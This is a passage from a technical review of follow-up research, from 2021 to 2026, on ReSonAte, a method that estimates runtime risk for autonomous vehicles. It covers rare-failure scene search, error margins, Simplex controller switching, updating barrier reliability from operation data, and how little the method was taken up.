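When the ReSonAte paper appeared, Hartsell and colleagues described the underwater results as preliminary and said that large-scale validation was still under way. Hartsell completed a dissertation a few months later, in September 2021. Its abstract lists the risk method as one of four contributions but gives no result from the underwater validation. Vanderbilt's project page, *Dynamic Assurance*, mentions only demonstrations in simulation and lists no later underwater study. Another Vanderbilt dissertation on runtime risk, *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a remote-controlled car and the CARLA simulator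 instead.

Stojcsics and colleagues planned to move their software from the simulator to a real BlueROV2. According to *UUV Activity definitions*, another page of the toolchain's documentation, the code was ready to run on the vehicle but was not yet part of the public release. Running it at sea would test the thruster repair fairly directly. Testing the collision estimates would take much longer, because the team would have to count real collisions, or at least near misses, over many missions.

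## What followed, 2021 to 2026

The next published use of ReSonAte was again in simulation. The 2021 version left five problems open: finding rare failures, putting error margins on the estimates, forecasting how the risk will change, using it to make decisions, and correcting the probabilities once a vehicle is in service. Researchers worked on most of these over the next five years, but usually with methods other than ReSonAte.

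### Searching for rare failures

In 2022, Ramakrishna and colleagues replaced the random sampling of 2021 with a search that used ReSonAte's own estimate to find dangerous scenes. They ran a simulated car through one CARLA scene after another and scored each:

risk score = average hazard rate during the scene + infraction score

The infraction score adds 0.7 for running a stop sign, 0.8 for running a red light, and a term for leaving the route. A scene counts as high-risk if its score is above 0.65, the 95th percentile of scores in an earlier set of calibration scenes.

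Vanderbilt researchers wrote two scene samplers. One, Random Neighborhood Search, draws scenes at random until it finds a high-risk one, then tries similar scenes, for example with slightly more or less rain. When it has covered that neighbourhood, it jumps to a new random scene.

Guided Bayesian Optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model predicts a score for any untried scene and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The sampler adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted score and runs the scene with the highest total, so it visits regions with high scores as well as regions with few samples.

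Each sampler produced 250 scenes. The baselines were random search, a regular grid and a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Minutes for 250 scenes | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 | 34 |
| Random Neighborhood Search | 83% | 332 | 38 |
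| Guided Bayesian Optimization | 92% | 897 | 15 |

Guided Bayesian Optimization had the highest percentage of high-risk scenes but found the fewest per hour, because the time needed to fit its model grows with the cube of the number of scenes. It also had the advantage of starting with the random sampler's results. The simpler sampler is the better choice for a team with limited computing time.

The percentages measure danger less directly than they seem to, since ReSonAte's estimate is part of the score that defines "high risk". A sampler can do well by finding scenes that ReSonAte rates as dangerous, whether or not the car commits any infractions in them. In these tests, infractions stayed low even where the estimated risk was high. Ramakrishna and colleagues explain that the driving network was trained well enough to avoid infractions and that the emergency brake worked well enough to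 stop the car.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with ReSonAte's estimate. The network and the brake are the barriers in its diagram, so if they worked well, the estimated hazard rate should have been low too. The estimate may have been too high because the 2022 formula kept the 2021 value of 0.4 for the network's average success probability. The 2021 car had also crashed less often than ReSonAte estimated when the estimate was high.

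High-risk scenes were also common in the experiment. With random search, 66% of the new scenes exceeded a threshold set at the 95th percentile, compared with the roughly 5% expected if they had resembled the calibration scenes. The experiment therefore tested how well the samplers concentrate on common bad conditions, which is easier than finding a failure that occurs once in 100,000 scenes.

The search showed that the car performed poorly at dusk in heavy rain, so the team retrained the network on its original data plus 50 high-risk scenes from Random Neighborhood Search. On 80 test scenes, the number with infractions fell from 11 to 6, although both versions still ran red lights. The difference of five scenes could be due to chance. The test set also included scenes in which the system had failed before, which may have favoured the new network, and the team did not retrain with 50 random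 scenes for comparison.

A better sampler that searches for bad scenes would show engineers where a car fails, but not how often it will meet such scenes on the road. To get an accident rate, they would have to weight each scene by how common it is in normal driving.

### Error margins

ReSonAte gives its hazard rate as a single number without an uncertainty range, as did the 2022 work. The missing range matters most for barriers that rarely fail. If a barrier succeeds in all of 22 test runs, Laplace's rule puts its failure probability at 1/24, or 0.042, and the same reasoning gives a 95% chance that the true value is below 0.12. At that upper limit, the hazard rate would be almost three times the estimate.

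Engineers could carry such ranges through the calculation by repeating it many times, drawing new probabilities at random from the ranges each time. Denney and Pai also describe each barrier's reliability by a range of values, but their prototype software carries only the averages through the calculation. They plan to add the uncertainty later.

### Forecasts and decisions

ReSonAte's developers meant it to guide decisions. Vanderbilt University describes the hazard rate as an input to high-level decisions during operation. Ramakrishna's slides, *Designing Safe Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, place ReSonAte between the monitors, which report the state, and a decision manager that could, for example, select a controller. The slides give no results for the decision step. Ramakrishna's dissertation follows the same order of detecting that an assumption no longer holds, estimating the risk,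 and then choosing a control action to reduce it.

The Simplex architecture is the usual solution to the old problem of choosing between controllers. It pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can verify with a safer one and adds a rule for switching between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design a new rule for each system. An estimate of current risk is an obvious basis for such a rule.

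Vanderbilt had already worked on switching between controllers. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaced the abrupt switch with a weighted mix of the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) addressed another weakness of conventional Simplex systems, which usually stay with the safe controller after switching to it, even when the danger has passed.

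The simulated car had a camera-based neural network as its fast controller and CARLA's autopilot as its safe one. A second neural network estimates each controller's average speed and likelihood of a collision in the current conditions, and the car uses the controller with the better balance of speed and collision risk. When the car switches to the autopilot, it has to do so quickly.

The switch back can take longer because the autopilot drives in the meantime. A planner simulates the next three stretches of road, including possible changes in weather and traffic and new sensor faults, and compares the results of switching and staying. With 500 simulations per decision, this took 0.94 seconds on average. Other rules forbid switching back at junctions, in roundabouts and during lane changes.

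This planner forecasts changes in conditions, which ReSonAte does not. ReSonAte assumes that conditions stay as they are when it converts a hazard rate to a probability, so a car driving towards a storm gets no warning until the rain begins. But Luo and colleagues learned their weather and traffic models from the same simulator in which they tested the car, so real weather would be a harder test.

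The Dynamic Simplex experiments included 30 runs of each configuration on each track, with results reported for four tracks. On the motorway track, Dynamic Simplex took a median of 362 seconds, compared with 607 for the autopilot alone and 291 for the camera network alone. Without sensor faults, it failed to finish only one of 120 runs. The autopilot was an odd choice of safe controller, since it failed all 30 runs on the suburban track. With the centre camera permanently blocked, Dynamic Simplex failed 6 of 30 runs on that track.

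Dynamic Simplex does not use ReSonAte's risk estimates, even though Ramakrishna and Karsai worked on both. It gets the collision likelihood entirely from the second neural network, which the team trained on 111,800 short simulations with each controller. The team cites the 2021 ReSonAte paper only for its account of sensor faults and its method of detecting a blocked camera.

With that much data, a neural network can learn how conditions combine, for example that three blurred cameras are far worse than one. This gives it a clear advantage over a bow-tie diagram, but it is harder to inspect because it doesn't show which safeguard has weakened. Luo and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so their results don't show whether ReSonAte would have made better or worse switching decisions.

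### Learning from operation

Engineers estimate ReSonAte's probabilities before a vehicle enters service. If a barrier wears out, or was never as good as the simulations suggested, ReSonAte keeps using the old estimates until someone measures the barrier again.

Sigdel's student project, a plugin for the ALC toolchain, already automates the extraction of collisions from recorded runs, which such an update would require. A real vehicle with the same robot software as the simulated BlueROV2 could produce similar recordings, but someone would still have to determine from them when a barrier had failed. The project's slides contain no risk figures.

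Denney and Pai work out the update itself, revising the reliability of the barriers in their bow-tie diagram between missions. In their taxiing aircraft, one barrier should disengage the camera-based position estimate when it becomes unreliable. In an invented example, this barrier fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, which gives a reliability of 24/32, or 0.75. Then the operator allows the aircraft to stray further before the barrier acts, so as to move more aircraft along the runway. The next 10 operations bring 4 failures by the original standard, and the reliability becomes

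(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714.

No aircraft leaves the runway in the example, but the new figure raises the estimated probability of one going off the side from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, which is still in the "low" risk category. The operator then relaxes the emergency brake as well, and the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, fifteen times the original and above the permitted level.

The method depends on counting the right events. Denney and Pai count the six operations without a failure as successes for the barrier. But when they update the frequency of the threat, obscured runway markings, they assume that it occurred only in the four operations in which the barrier failed. If the threat occurred only in those four, the barrier failed every time it was needed, and its reliability should fall to 24/36, or 0.67. If the threat occurred in all ten, it is more common than they calculate.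 Either way, the risk rises by more than their figure of about 49%. Operators would therefore have to record how often each barrier was needed, as well as how often it failed.

Small samples are another limitation. The original estimate of 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.075, roughly twice the drop to 0.714. Ten operations are too few to show that the barrier has worsened, so the method needs a long record or a large fleet.

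Engineers could combine ReSonAte with this method by using records from each mission to correct ReSonAte's success probabilities, with a separate count for each weather condition or fault. The vehicle could then use the corrected probabilities on its next mission. Keeping separate counts would make the already small samples even smaller.

### Drift or needless stops

Aviation authorities call the slow rise in risk in Denney and Pai's example practical drift. Because of it, Denney and Pai are wary of trading safety against performance by situation. For such trade-offs they cite only SINADRA, a German method, and a 2019 proposal by Trapp and Weiss. They don't mention ReSonAte, but their warning seems to fit Dynamic Simplex well, since its score weighs speed directly against the likelihood of a collision.

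SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), from the software engineering research institute Fraunhofer IESE, uses a Bayesian network to estimate the risk of a planned manoeuvre from the road layout, light, weather, traffic rules and behaviour of others nearby. Schneider, Reich and colleagues argue for such methods in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024). A system designed for the worst case stops in many situations where it could safely continue. Fixed safe-distance rules can also make a car overly cautious, and they suspect this may even reduce safety, because human drivers often break those rules.

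Schneider and colleagues describe layers of protection, so that safety does not depend entirely on the risk estimate. A conventionally engineered safeguard remains the last defence, and the adaptive layers should work well enough that it rarely has to act. This addresses part of Denney and Pai's concern, as long as the adaptive layers cannot loosen that safeguard.

The two positions are also more compatible than they seem. A car that follows approved limits for dry and wet roads changes its behaviour with the weather, but the limits set by its engineers do not change. Drift begins when people change those limits after a quiet period, or when the estimates behind them were too low from the start. Measurements of the barriers, taken between missions, would help detect both problems. A vehicle that used ReSonAte to decide when to continue would need these measurements, because its own risk estimate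 cannot show that the probabilities behind it are out of date.

### Uptake by 2026

Other groups kept working on safety assurance during operation, with little sign that they built on ReSonAte. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents assurance cases that software can re-evaluate with live data, and applies them to an autonomous underwater vehicle. Its survey of related work does not mention ReSonAte, although ReSonAte had a similar aim and was applied to a similar vehicle.

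Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, reviewed how systems that adjust themselves choose what to do. Most weigh the expected benefit and some also weigh the cost, but the essay concludes that estimated risk "has been largely ignored so far". This conclusion may be somewhat too strong, because the essay discusses only a handful of papers on risk and leaves out ReSonAte, which had appeared at a symposium on such systems. The omission is also a sign that ReSonAte received little attention.

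Work on real vehicles was still at an earlier stage. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) draws on a German project with four prototype automated vehicles, in which engineers had trouble agreeing on which measurements each part of the vehicle should supply to the others. Some of the most important quantities, such as the probability of missing a pedestrian, cannot be measured directly while driving, so engineers have to infer them from signs such as the weather, the time of day or the network's uncertainty. ReSonAte would need the same information to calculate risk on the road.

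Research on switching controllers also continued, using proofs instead of accident probabilities. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) calculate the region from which a safe controller can still bring a mobile robot back under control, and adjust that region to current conditions. This gives a firmer guarantee than an estimated hazard rate, but only for hazards that the equations of motion describe, and a pedestrian stepping into the road is harder to include.

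None of these later works reports a trial of ReSonAte's risk estimates on a physical vehicle, and those from 2025 and 2026 report no new tests of the method.
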